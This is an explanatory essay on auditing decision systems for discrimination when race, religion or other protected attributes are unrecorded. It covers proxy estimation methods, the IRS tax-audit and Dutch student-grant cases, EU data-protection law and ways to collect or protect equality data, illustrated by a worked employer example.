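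Despite these flaws, several validation studies have found the probabilities fairly well calibrated. For example, about 80% of the people given an 80% probability of belonging to a group do belong to it.

### Why good guesses can give a wrong gap

An auditor can use these probabilities to estimate the gap between groups in two common ways. Thresholding assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it passes a cut-off, and drops everyone else. Weighting counts an applicant with an 80% probability of belonging to a minority as 0.8 of a minority applicant and 0.2 of a majority applicant.

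Chen and colleagues worked out when each method fails. In one of their examples, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one, and the true approval rates of the two racial groups are 70% and 30%. Thresholding assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to the first group and everyone in the poor one to the second, which gives a gap of 100 percentage points instead of 40. Weighting gives exactly 40, because within each neighbourhood this lender's decisions don't depend on race.

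Most lenders may not be so consistent. For a group $u$, with proxies $Z$ and decision $Y$, the error in the weighted approval rate in a very large sample is

$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbb{1}\{A=u\},\,Y \mid Z)\right]}{\Pr(A=u)}$$

The covariance measures whether members of the group have better or worse outcomes than other people with the same proxies. If minority applicants are refused more often than neighbours who share their surname, weighting understates the gap.

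Chen and colleagues checked this on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which include applicants' self-reported race. Their only proxy for race was the applicant's census tract, a small neighbourhood. Thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. The lower cut-off did better only because two errors partly cancelled out, which may not happen in other data.

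The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the investigation that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally, a car lender. Critics pointed to research suggesting that the method exaggerates disparities.

Weighting can also miss most of a gap. McCartan and colleagues tested it on North Carolina's voter file, which records both race and party. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the usual BISG estimate was 24.1. Their own method gave 48.5. It assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome. Under that assumption, if people with typically Black surnames register as Democrats more often than their neighbours, the difference must be due to race.

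This assumption is plausible for party registration but much less safe in hiring, where recruiters may react to the name itself. A rejection caused by a minority-sounding surname violates it, and hiring audits are partly meant to find such rejections.

### A postcode proxy for the 1,000 applicants

The employer with 1,000 applicants shortlists 50% of majority applicants and 20% of minority applicants, a true gap of 30 points. Suppose many minority families live in certain postcodes, and the employer flags every applicant from those postcodes. It flags 140 of the 200 minority applicants and 80 of the 800 majority applicants.

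If the model ignores postcode and the gap comes from something else, such as applicants' schools, the proxy's errors are unrelated to selection. The model shortlists 28 minority and 40 majority applicants from the flagged postcodes, or 68 of 220 (30.9%). Elsewhere it shortlists 372 of 780 (47.7%). The employer sees a gap of only 17 points, because each of its guessed groups contains people from both real groups.

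It can undo the dilution if it knows how many minority applicants each guessed group contains. The true shares are 63.6% (140 of 220) among flagged applicants and 7.7% (60 of 780) among the rest. The visible gap is the real gap multiplied by the difference between these shares, so

$$\frac{47.7 - 30.9}{63.6 - 7.7} = \frac{16.8}{55.9} = 0.30$$

The correction fails if the model itself penalises the flagged postcodes. Suppose it shortlists 14 of the 140 minority applicants there and 8 of the 80 majority applicants, while the total shortlisted from each group stays the same. The flagged applicants then have a rate of 10%, compared with 53.6% for the rest. The visible gap is 44 points, and the correction raises it to 78, more than twice the true gap.

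The employer could notice the error here, because a 78-point gap would require a shortlisting rate of −18% for minority applicants. With a milder penalty, the estimate would still be wrong but would look plausible.

Weighting has the opposite weakness. When the model ignores postcode, weighting finds only 10 of the 30 points, while the correction is exactly right. But for the employer whose model favoured the north of the city and treated everyone within each area alike, weighting would give the right answer and the correction would report a gap of 113 points. To choose between them, the employer needs to know how the model discriminates, which is part of what it wants to find out.

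### What the proxy proves without assumptions

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show that unless the proxies perfectly predict either the attribute or the decision, no amount of data determines the gap between groups, because different gaps fit the same records equally well. They therefore calculate the full range of gaps that the records allow.

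For demographic parity with two groups, the calculation is simple. Take an area with $n$ applicants, of whom $k$ belong to the minority and $s$ are on the shortlist. The number $m$ of minority applicants on the shortlist must satisfy

$$\max(0,\; s+k-n) \;\le\; m \;\le\; \min(s,\,k)$$

When the model ignores postcode, between 0 and 68 of the shortlisted applicants from the flagged postcodes belong to the minority, as do between 0 and 60 of those from elsewhere, for a total between 0 and 128. The true gap could therefore be anything from 55 points against the minority to 25 points against the majority. Without postcodes, the gap against the majority could have been as large as 70 points, so the proxy narrows the range but does not show which group is worse off.

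The table adds a third model, which favours the flagged postcodes because the office is there, so applicants would have short commutes. In those postcodes, it shortlists 32 of the 140 minority applicants and 44 of the 80 majority applicants. Elsewhere, it shortlists 8 of 60 minority applicants and 356 of 720 majority applicants. All three models have a true gap of 30 points. Positive numbers mean the minority does worse.

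| Method | Model ignores postcode | Model penalises flagged postcodes | Model favours flagged postcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat flagged applicants as the minority | 17 | 44 | 12 |
| Weight by probability | 10 | 26 | 7 |
| Divide by the difference in shares | 30 | 78 | 22 |
| Range of possible gaps | −25 to 55 | 4 to 55 | −30 to 55 |

The range always contains the true value, and for the second model it excludes zero. So that employer could tell from postcodes alone that its shortlist disadvantages the minority, but not by how much.

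Real proxies often do worse. Kallus and colleagues tested county, income and both together as proxies for race on 14,903 mortgage applications. The resulting ranges of possible gaps contained the true racial gaps, but they were wide and included zero. Assuming that people with similar incomes have similar chances narrowed them only slightly. The ranges were much tighter in a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, because patients' genetic data predicted their race very well. Few employers or banks have a proxy that strong, and few people would want them to have one.

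### Estimating shares with a small labelled sample

Fabris and colleagues use a technique called quantification, which estimates how many members of a group a sample contains without trying to classify each person correctly. The auditor needs a small set of people who have stated their attribute, perhaps in a voluntary survey. From this set the auditor learns how often a classifier flags members of the group ($tpr$) and how often it wrongly flags others ($fpr$). If it flags a share $\hat{p}$ of a new sample, the group's actual share is

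$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - fpr}{tpr - fpr}$$

Fabris and colleagues learn these error rates separately for people with a favourable decision and people with an unfavourable one. This corrects the estimate for the employer whose model penalises the flagged postcodes. On its shortlist, the proxy flags 35% of minority applicants, 2% of majority applicants and 5% of everyone. The formula gives a minority share of 3/33, or 9.1%, which is 40 of the 440 people. Among the rejected, the corresponding figures are 78.8%, 18% and 35.4%, which gives 160 minority applicants. The employer therefore estimates that it shortlisted 40 of 200 minority applicants, which matches the true rate of 20%. If it used one pair of error rates for everyone, 70% and 10%, it would estimate that −8% of its shortlist belonged to the minority.

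The employer needs real answers to learn the separate error rates. If it asked a random quarter of its applicants, only about ten of those asked would be shortlisted minority applicants, so its estimate of the 35% would be rough. With a random sample it could also compare the groups' shortlisting rates directly among the people who answered. Quantification is more useful when the labelled people differ from those under test, for example because they applied last year and the proportion of minority applicants has since changed. It still works as long as the classifier's outputs for each group are distributed much as before.

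In one set of experiments, Fabris and colleagues changed the make-up of the test data so that the true gap varied widely. On the Adult census data, the best method's estimate of the gap between men and women was off by 5.5 percentage points on average, compared with 38 for thresholding and 30 for weighting. It did much worse on COMPAS, where its estimate of the gap between Black and white defendants was off by 17 points, and on Taiwanese credit card data, where its estimate of the gap between the sexes was off by 19. Some of the methods estimated gaps well but guessed individuals' attributes badly, which is good for privacy because the same software would be a poor tool for identifying people.

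All these experiments on people's records used race or sex. Researchers can check a proxy only on people whose real attribute is recorded, and hardly any fairness datasets record religion, disability or sexual orientation. The methods are therefore largely untested on those attributes, and success with race is a poor guide to how well they would work. Surnames and neighbourhoods help predict race in the US because of its history of migration and segregation, but they are little help in predicting whether someone is gay or has epilepsy.

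The census of England and Wales asks about both religion and sexual orientation, so a British auditor could use the makeup of a person's area as a weak proxy for either. Researchers could also hide the disability answers in Folktables, estimate the gaps from the other columns and check how far off the estimates were.

### The American tax audits

The largest real application is a study of audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not record taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited about 780,000. They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and a census area of 600 to 3,000 people.

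They then used the two flawed estimators against each other. Let $B$ be 1 for a Black taxpayer, $b$ the estimated probability of being Black, and $Y$ be 1 for an audit. Weighting gives a gap $D_p$, and fitting a straight line through audits and probabilities gives a gap $D_l$. With a yes-or-no proxy like the flagged postcodes, the line is the same as dividing by the difference in shares. If $D$ is the true gap, then

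$$D_p = D - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,B \mid b)]}{\mathrm{Var}(B)}, \qquad D_l = D + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,b \mid B)]}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

If both covariances have the same sign, the true value lies between the two estimates. The first is positive if Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with more typically Black names and neighbourhoods face more audits. For the employer whose model penalises the flagged postcodes, the signs match, and the estimates of 26 and 78 lie on either side of the true value of 30. For the employer whose model favours those postcodes, the signs differ, and the estimates of 7 and 22 are both too low.

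Elzayn and colleagues needed real data on race to check the condition. They matched names and addresses with North Carolina's voter records, which linked about 2.5 million taxpayers to their self-reported race. Both covariances were positive.

The audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than for others, compared with an overall rate of 0.54%, so the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often. The assumption-free ranges of Kallus and colleagues could not establish which group faced more audits, so this finding depended largely on the North Carolina data. Its weakness is that registered voters in one state, fewer than half of whom could be matched, represent the whole country. The analysis partly compensates by reweighting them to resemble American taxpayers in general.

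The racial gap in audit rates was large among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate other ways of selecting claimants for audit. If the IRS had aimed to find as much unpaid tax as possible, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. The gap came largely from its decision to look for overclaimed credits instead of unreported income. An agency can therefore learn a lot about its own discrimination without asking for race on its forms, if someone else has recorded race for a good sample of the same people.

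### The Dutch student grants

Dutch investigators avoided guessing the attribute by using a national statistics office. DUO, the Dutch education agency, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents, and it selected some of them for fraud checks. In 2023 journalists reported that 367 of the 376 students (97.6%) whom lawyers had helped in disputes over the checks had a migration background. This figure is a poor measure of bias because students who find a lawyer may differ from the others DUO checked.

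DUO commissioned Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that examines algorithms, to investigate. For its first report, the foundation could test the selection criteria but lacked data on students' origin, so it could not determine whether the criteria caused indirect discrimination. On 1 March 2024, the minister apologised for indirect discrimination, relying on a separate investigation by the consultancy PwC. *Studiefinanciering* (2024), a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, records the apology and the promise of further data.

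On 6 May, Statistics Netherlands supplied the missing figures for five years between 2014 and 2022. The figures gave the origin of students at each step of the process, for groups rather than individuals (Algorithm Audit, 2024, addendum). The earlier evidence had rested on surnames and assessments, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*. The official figures suggested a stronger bias. Random errors in a proxy make a gap look smaller than it is, as with the employer's 17 points, so the surnames may have hidden part of the bias. Other differences between the investigations could also explain the change.

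DUO discriminated by origin, even though PwC found that data on origin played no direct role in the selection. Soepboer and Dijkgraaf (2024) refer to this finding in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, an exchange between an MP and the minister.

Measuring demographic parity requires only group figures. If a statistics office told the employer that 40 of its 440 shortlisted applicants and 160 of its 560 rejected ones belonged to the minority, the employer could calculate the 30-point gap in shortlisting rates without learning anyone's ethnicity. In practice, a statistics office may help a public agency under political pressure more readily than a private company, and it can report only the data it holds. An office that defines origin by country of birth would also miss discrimination against people whose families arrived generations ago.

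### Invented applicants

An auditor can also use invented applicants. In a paired test, the auditor writes two applications that differ only in a sign of the protected attribute, such as the applicant's name, and compares the results. Researchers have long sent such pairs to employers and landlords. Software is much easier to test this way, because the auditor can submit thousands of pairs.

Suppose the auditor writes 500 CVs, each in two versions, one that mentions volunteering at a church and one that mentions volunteering at a mosque. The model shortlists 225 of the church versions and 190 of the mosque versions, a difference of 7 percentage points. In 50 pairs it shortlists only the church version, and in 15 only the mosque version. The margin of error on the difference is about 3 points. It would be about 6 if the auditor had compared two separate sets of 500 CVs, because differences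 between candidates would have added noise.

An auditor who invents the candidates knows each one's religion. No real person has to disclose anything, so the GDPR's ban on processing special category data does not prevent the audit. This helps to explain why researchers have studied bias against Muslims in language models but neglected it in decisions about jobs or loans. A tester can write any religion into a prompt, but a credit model that reads a fixed table of income, debts and age has no field for it, and the fairness datasets that could supply real cases do not record it.

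An employer can now use a language model to read CVs, so a paired test of the model examines something close to a real decision. But the test measures how the model reacts to a sign of religion rather than how religious groups fare. For the employer whose model favours the north of the city, changing the surname on a CV would not change the result, so a paired test on names would find no bias even though the real gap is 30 points. The test would find the cause only if the auditor thought to vary the postcode.

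The test can also exaggerate the harm, for example if a model reacts strongly to the word "mosque" but few Muslim applicants mention one. Signs of different attributes are also hard to separate. A name like Mohammed suggests both religion and ethnic origin, so a tester interested in religion should keep the name the same and vary only the religious activity. For sexual orientation or disability, a CV that mentions an LGBT society or a wheelchair sports team represents only the applicants who choose to disclose these facts. Measuring what happens to the others still requires data about real people.

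### Training without groups

Some methods try to make a model fairer without identifying any group. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) describes techniques that aim to improve results for the worst-served group, whoever its members are. During training, such a technique may give more weight to people for whom the model makes large errors, on the theory that a neglected minority is likely to be among them.

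This can help when a model performs badly for a group because it has seen few examples of it. It generally targets equal accuracy and does not guarantee demographic parity. If the employer's past recruiters unfairly rejected minority applicants, a model that copies their decisions makes no errors according to the training data, so the technique has nothing to correct. The people the model gets most wrong may also be unusual cases from every group. Without data on ethnicity, the employer still cannot tell whether the gap has closed.

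### Is guessing more intrusive than asking?

Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, questions whether guessing people's religion or ethnicity protects their privacy better than asking. The CJEU treats inferred special category data like any other special category data, so guessing does not avoid the GDPR's ban on processing it. Papageorgiou argues that surnames and addresses can also count as sensitive when an organisation uses them to infer ethnicity. Guessing therefore uses more data than asking, and more of it is sensitive. It also takes away people's control over how others describe them, because an applicant can leave a question blank but may never learn that software has put her in an ethnic group, perhaps the wrong one.

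Her analysis applies the AI Act's strict necessity test, which Article 4a keeps. The test also covers how effective and practical each method is. Real answers of good quality are more accurate than guesses, but guessing costs less because the organisation already has the names and addresses.

The comparison is less one-sided on the risk of misuse. Anyone who wants to persecute people for their religion can directly use a stored list of their actual religions, and governments have used population records this way. Someone who steals a list of surnames and postcodes still has to work out who belongs to which group. Papageorgiou finds this risk closer to the purpose of the rules than the loss of control is, and she concludes that the answer depends on the case. She adds that a guess may be the better measure when discrimination is based on how others perceive someone's race.

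Methods that produce only group figures may carry less legal risk. Papageorgiou notes that when a method yields only a figure such as the share of women in a dataset, whether that figure relates to a person is open to dispute. Calculating the range of possible gaps requires only the number of applicants and shortlisted people in each postcode, and the minority's share there. Quantification is harder to classify, because most versions score each person before estimating the total.

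An employer that relies on Article 4a will struggle to justify guessing every applicant's ethnicity from their surname if it could have asked them on a voluntary form. Its case is stronger if it tried the form and too few people replied, or if the replies came mostly from successful applicants. The answers it received would then help it check the guesses.

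## Should more of this data be collected, and how could it be protected?

Guesses based on surnames and postcodes can be trusted only as far as they have been checked against people's real answers. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius did not settle whether lawmakers should make those answers easier to collect. In *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, a short summary of their research, they recall deciding that a new exception to the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data was a good idea. After a night's sleep, one of them called the other to say that the risks were too high. They concluded that politicians should strike the balance after a thorough debate.

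The arguments from 2023 predate Article 4a of the EU's AI Act, which now lets organisations use special category data, under strict conditions, to test their own AI systems. A wider exception could also cover decisions people make without AI, or let organisations share the data with regulators and researchers. The 2023 arguments apply to those extensions too.

### Finding and proving discrimination

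The main argument for an exception is that an organisation that knows its applicants' ethnicity can find out whether its model discriminates, and can then improve the model or stop using it. Regulators and researchers could also check organisations more easily, though van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that researchers could do this only if the organisation shared its data.

Some discrimination can be found without data on protected attributes. Paired tests can show whether changing a name changes a model's output, and in the Dutch student-grant case the minister apologised before the official figures arrived. But measuring how large a gap is among real people requires knowing the attribute for at least some of them. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention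 asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local bodies often left it out, so the particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latino people stayed largely hidden until the data improved.

Rejected applicants may need the figures even more than organisations do. Suppose someone from the second minority community sues the employer with 1,000 applicants. She knows only that it rejected her, but group figures would let her show that it shortlisted 5 of 100 people from her community and 400 of 800 from the majority. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive, a claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. National rules may let claimants use statistics to establish those facts, and a gap of 45 percentage points would probably be enough.

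It is less clear how often such figures decide cases. A 2022 survey by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, found that nobody had yet mapped how its members use equality data. Equinet's *Good Practice Compendium of Equality Data Uses in Discrimination Cases* (2025) grew out of that survey.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius add a symbolic argument for collecting the data, that people may trust an organisation more if they know it tests for discrimination. They also list the opposite argument, that people may trust it more if it doesn't collect sensitive data. They consider neither argument strong.

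### Leaks and new uses

Many people dislike having their religion or ethnicity on file, even if nobody ever looks at it. The EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights both accept that merely storing personal data can interfere with fundamental rights. An exception could still be justified if the interference is proportionate.

The consequences of a leak or a new use are more serious. A company that holds data on customers' sexual orientation might later use it for marketing, and the police might demand access. The worst case van Bekkum describes involves the Dutch population register, which recorded each person's religion and ethnicity. During the German occupation, the Nazis used it, with IBM machines, to compile lists of Jewish people in Amsterdam. He also cites William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, who collected ten cases in which population data facilitated human rights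 abuses. They describe how regimes use statistics "to define, find, and attack an initially dispersed target population".

Data can sometimes be used to harm a group even without names. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans by small area, which helped the army plan their removal to internment camps. A fairness audit that publishes only totals is much safer than a list of people, but totals for small areas can still be dangerous.

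Organisations can also repurpose data without malice. Andrus and Villeneuve describe PATTERN, a tool the US government developed in 2019 from prisoners' criminal records and demographic data to estimate their risk of reoffending and guide rehabilitation programmes. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to choose which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic, although the data had not been collected for that purpose.

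Misuse by one organisation can also make people less willing to share personal data with others. After users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer stated it on the app.

The seriousness of these risks depends on how many people's data an organisation keeps and for how long. If the employer stored the ethnicity of all 1,000 applicants for ten years, that would create 10,000 record-years of exposure. Storing the ethnicity of a random quarter of them for one month would create about 21. If the chance of a leak is roughly constant over time, the second plan creates nearly 500 times less exposure. The Dutch register was useful to the occupiers because it was permanent and covered everyone. Legal limits on re-use offer no protection against a government that ignores them, so prompt deletion is a better safeguard.

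### The harm of being classified

Even if the data never leaks, the categories can do harm. Andrus and Villeneuve distinguish between putting someone in the wrong category and offering no category that fits, as when a form has no option for non-binary people. Either can feel like a rejection. They also cite the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effect", in which people come to see themselves through the category they are given and change their behaviour to match it or escape it.

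The choice of category affects the measurement too. The race people tick on a form may differ from the race others take them to be. If recruiters reject an applicant because they think she is Black, but she describes herself as multiracial, a form that records only her own description will miss some of the discrimination. An auditor therefore needs some idea of how the discrimination happens before deciding what to ask.

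The objection is weaker against a one-off audit than against a platform that uses the categories to decide what people see. Andrus and Villeneuve accept that the looping effect is unlikely to be the main risk when an organisation collects data only to compare outcomes. They suggest letting people update their answers if the organisation keeps the data for a long time.

Data collection can also harm people who never share their data, because a system can learn patterns from those who disclosed an attribute and apply them to similar people who did not. US immigration authorities, for instance, bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented migrants. A person's consent to share data therefore does not ensure that sharing it is harmless to the rest of the group.

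### Pretexts and gaps that nobody closes

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius worry that some firms would be tempted to collect large amounts of sensitive data and claim they needed it to fight discrimination, though they give no example of a firm doing so. Such fraud may be less likely than a fairness team collecting the data honestly and another team later finding a use for it. A rule against re-use addresses both problems, but regulators would have to check that organisations follow it.

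Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses raised a broader objection in a 2021 report for European Digital Rights, a network of civil society groups. Van Bekkum quotes their warning that policies promoting "de-biasing" could encourage companies to gather more data on the people most vulnerable to surveillance. They also argue that technical de-biasing treats bias as a statistical matter and leaves out the varied needs of the people affected.

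Andrus and Villeneuve share much of this criticism. A company that holds the data also chooses the test, and so decides what counts as fair. Suppose the employer added minority applicants to its shortlist until it included half of the merged minority, the same share as for the majority. It could truthfully report equal rates even if it had shortlisted 90% of one minority community and only 10% of the other. Insurers went further when they used statistics to defend "actuarial fairness", the idea that people should pay for their own risk, even where this meant higher prices for a protected group.

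Comparing groups also misses some harms. Andrus and Villeneuve argue that, for certain systems, the greater harm may come from using them at all, and that searching for bias can distract from this. That is a good reason not to treat a passed test as approval, but a weaker reason not to test, because test results sometimes lead an organisation to give up a system. Amazon, for example, abandoned a recruitment tool that marked down CVs mentioning organisations such as "Women Who Code".

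Not all groups that represent the people affected oppose collection. The European Network Against Racism (ENAR) has published fact sheets to correct misconceptions about equality data and recommend ways of collecting it that respect human rights. It presents data collection as a necessary step in planning action against discrimination at work.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius's last objection is that measuring a disparity does not guarantee that anyone can correct it. Techniques for auditing and correcting AI were still at an early stage when they wrote, and Andrus and colleagues had found that practitioners knew few good examples to copy. The objection matters most if the only reason to collect data is to repair the model, because an organisation that cannot repair a model can still withdraw it, and a claimant can still go to court.

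These objections apply most strongly to permanent lists of named people held by the organisation being tested, and most fairness audits don't need such a list. The case for collecting more data is therefore stronger than the case for keeping more of these lists, provided there are ways to get the data without them.

### Five ways to get the data

| Route | Who holds the data | What it can measure | Main cost | Where it fails |
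|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-report | The organisation under test | Gaps in its own decisions | Forms, staff and legal review | People who refuse may differ from those who answer |
| Trusted third party or statistics office | The third party | Gaps in real decisions, for attributes it has on record | Secure links between records | Attributes that nobody has recorded |
| Secure computation | Nobody holds readable answers | Totals agreed in advance | Special software and two independent parties | Refusals, collusion and very small groups |
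| Data donation | A cooperative or a trustee | Questions that the members choose | Running an institution with its own experts | Volunteers may be untypical, and companies may withhold outcomes |
| Paid, consented dataset | The dataset's maker | How software performs on the participants | About $380 a person in Sony's case, before staff | It contains none of the organisation's own decisions |

Self-report is likely to give the most accurate answers but the fewest, according to Andrus and Villeneuve. Paying staff to label people from photographs gives a complete dataset with more mistakes, and it doesn't work for attributes that photographs don't show, such as sexual orientation. But labelling can be the better choice where discrimination depends on appearance, as when Airbnb wants to know whether hosts turn down guests who look Black.

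A third party could collect and store the data and run the tests. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest Statistics Netherlands, or researchers approved by a regulator, and say that the cost and feasibility need more study. The employer would send Statistics Netherlands a list of its 1,000 applicants with their results. Statistics Netherlands would match the list to its own records and return only four counts, the numbers of people shortlisted and rejected in each group.

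Because nobody has to fill in a form, refusals cannot distort the result, but applicants also lose their say in whether the test uses their data. The match creates no new list of people's origins if the office already holds the attribute. But if the office has to start collecting data on religion or sexual orientation for this purpose, it creates the kind of central register that the Dutch case shows to be dangerous.

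Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius also mention a regulatory sandbox, in which data protection authorities would supervise how the organisation stores and uses the data. They mention synthetic data as well, which would let organisations keep the original records for less time. But researchers dispute how useful synthetic data is for testing AI and whether it protects privacy much better than older anonymisation techniques.

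### Computing a total without seeing the answers

Secure multiparty computation lets two or more parties calculate a total without any of them seeing the individual answers. A simple version splits each answer into two numbers. Suppose the employer works with an equality body, and each applicant's answer is 1 if she belongs to the minority and 0 if she does not. Her browser sends the equality body a random number from 0 to 999. It sends the employer the number that, when added to the first, gives her answer if thousands are ignored.

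| Applicant | Answer | Sent to the employer | Sent to the equality body |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 584 | 417 |
| Second | 0 | 198 | 802 |
| Third | 1 | 906 | 95 |
| Total, ignoring thousands | 2 | 688 | 314 |

For the first applicant, 584 and 417 add up to 1,001, or 1 without the thousand. The employer sees only 584 and learns nothing about her answer, because every number from 0 to 999 is equally likely whatever she answered. The employer and the equality body each add up their own column and then exchange totals. The totals, 688 and 314, add up to 1,002, or 2 without the thousand, so two of the three applicants belong to the minority. If the employer also tells the equality body which application numbers are on the shortlist, they can count the two groups separately and find that 40 of 440 shortlisted applicants and 160 of 560 rejected applicants belong to the minority.

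The method fails if the two parties secretly combine their columns. They must also refuse requests that would reveal one person's answer, such as the total for a group of one. If the employer learned the total for 440 people and then for 439 of them, the difference would also reveal the remaining person's answer.

Applicants still have to answer, so uneven response remains a problem. However, job seekers in the survey by He and colleagues preferred split data to any other form of protection. Real systems are more complicated than this example, and in 2022 Andrus and Villeneuve described such methods as very experimental and not in common use. They also object that secure computation protects people from being identified but gives them no control over the categories, the choice of test or what happens afterwards.

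### Data that communities control

Andrus and Villeneuve want the people the data describes to have that control. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and govern it together. In a data trust, an independent trustee manages the pooled data and decides who may use it. Either could hold members' answers and run secure computations on them.

Their main precedent is Indigenous Data Sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves. Some tribes that ran their own data collection rejected "blood quantum", an outside standard that defines membership by ancestry, and defined membership themselves. A cooperative of disabled job seekers could likewise put blindness and diabetes in separate categories and ask about failures that an employer would not think to test for.

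But members can supply only part of the data a test needs. They know their disabilities, and perhaps whether they got an interview, but not how the same model treated everyone else. The employer has to provide that. Andrus and Villeneuve doubt that cooperatives and trusts will form unless outside pressure pushes companies to address discrimination. Payment for joining could also attract mainly poorer people, who would then give up more of their privacy than others.

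### Sony's image benchmark

Sony AI has tried the most expensive route, collecting new data from people who consent, on a large scale for images. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a public set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, for testing software that detects, verifies or describes people in pictures. FHIBE's participants described themselves, whereas most earlier datasets of this kind came from the web without consent, and researchers had to guess the race and gender of the people in them.

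*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) sets out the dataset's consent rules. Participants had to be adults and sign a form explaining that their images would be public and that someone might misuse them, for example for deepfakes. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, which for the typical participant was 12 times the local minimum wage. Sony promises to process withdrawals within 30 days, publish a new version without the images and tell every user to delete the old one. It cannot undo research or software that others have built with the withdrawn images.

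The images cost nearly $308,500 to collect, and checking, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000. That comes to roughly $74 per published image or $380 per person, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

FHIBE still leaves out much that a test for discrimination would need. Sony collected information on disability and pregnancy, which participants could decline to give, but publishes it, along with height, weight and country of residence, only as totals. Its list of collected attributes does not include religion or sexual orientation. It recorded ancestry instead of race, and pronouns instead of gender identity because pronouns are more likely to be public already. So although Sony had participants' consent, paid them generously and had a budget far beyond that of most research teams, the dataset cannot show whether software works worse for disabled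 people.

Sony excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and four US states (California, Illinois, Texas and Washington) from FHIBE. The four states have laws on privacy or biometric data that may explain their exclusion, although Hutiri and Hoag don't give a reason. EU residents could take part, and Xiang and colleagues believe that FHIBE is the first public dataset of its kind with images of consenting people from the EU. However, only 4.4% of the images come from Europe, compared with nearly 45% from Africa.

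The detail sometimes reduces the need for more data. Software that checks whether two photographs show the same person was less accurate for people who use "she", and Xiang and colleagues traced this to their more varied hairstyles. A developer could therefore make the software less sensitive to hair instead of gathering more pictures of this group. The results also show why one dataset is not enough. Software for finding people in pictures did better with darker skin on FHIBE but better with lighter skin on FACET, another benchmark. For one widely used program, the difference disappeared in the FHIBE images where most of the body was visible.

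Our employer could not use FHIBE to test its shortlist, because the dataset contains no job applications and its terms forbid using it to evaluate certain high-risk systems, including some in work and education. A dataset of paid participants can show that a tool performs worse for some people, but the employer needs its own records to see who was rejected.

### Groups of 20 people

All five routes run into trouble when a group is small. Suppose 20 of the employer's applicants share a rare identity and the model shortlists six of them, or 30%. The employer knows that figure exactly, but it also wants to know how the model would treat other applicants like them. The standard error, the usual measure of how far a rate may be off by chance, is

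$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{20}} \approx 0.10$$

or about 10 percentage points. The margin of error is roughly twice that, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. The model might treat this group as well as the majority, or much worse than the other minorities.

| People in the group | Standard error at a 30% rate | Applicants needed if the group is 1% of them |
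|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 points | 2,000 |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 10,000 |
| 500 | 2 points | 50,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 point | 200,000 |

Data minimisation makes this harder. A random quarter of the applicants was enough to reveal the gap between the majority and the merged minority, but it would include only about five people from this group, so the estimate for them would have a standard error of 20 points. The employer can't choose to survey more of the group's members, because it doesn't know who they are until they answer. Employers that rely on Article 4a also may not pool their files, since they must delete the data and may not pass it on.

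They may be able to pool totals instead. An employer could keep the count of six out of 20, delete the individual answers and add next year's count. After five years it would have about 100 people and a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, as long as the model had not changed. Ten employers that rent the same software could add up their counts through secure computation without seeing one another's figures. They would need to agree on the categories first, and a pooled rate of 30% could still hide one employer at 10% and another at 50%.

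Privacy protection also makes small groups the hardest to analyze. One method, k-anonymity, broadens categories until nobody in the file has a unique combination, which merges the rare identities that the test was supposed to examine. Differential privacy adds random noise to the results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person was in the data. At a common setting, the noise on a count is typically about 1.4 people, which shifts a rate by 0.2 percentage points in a group of 800 and by seven points in a group of 20.

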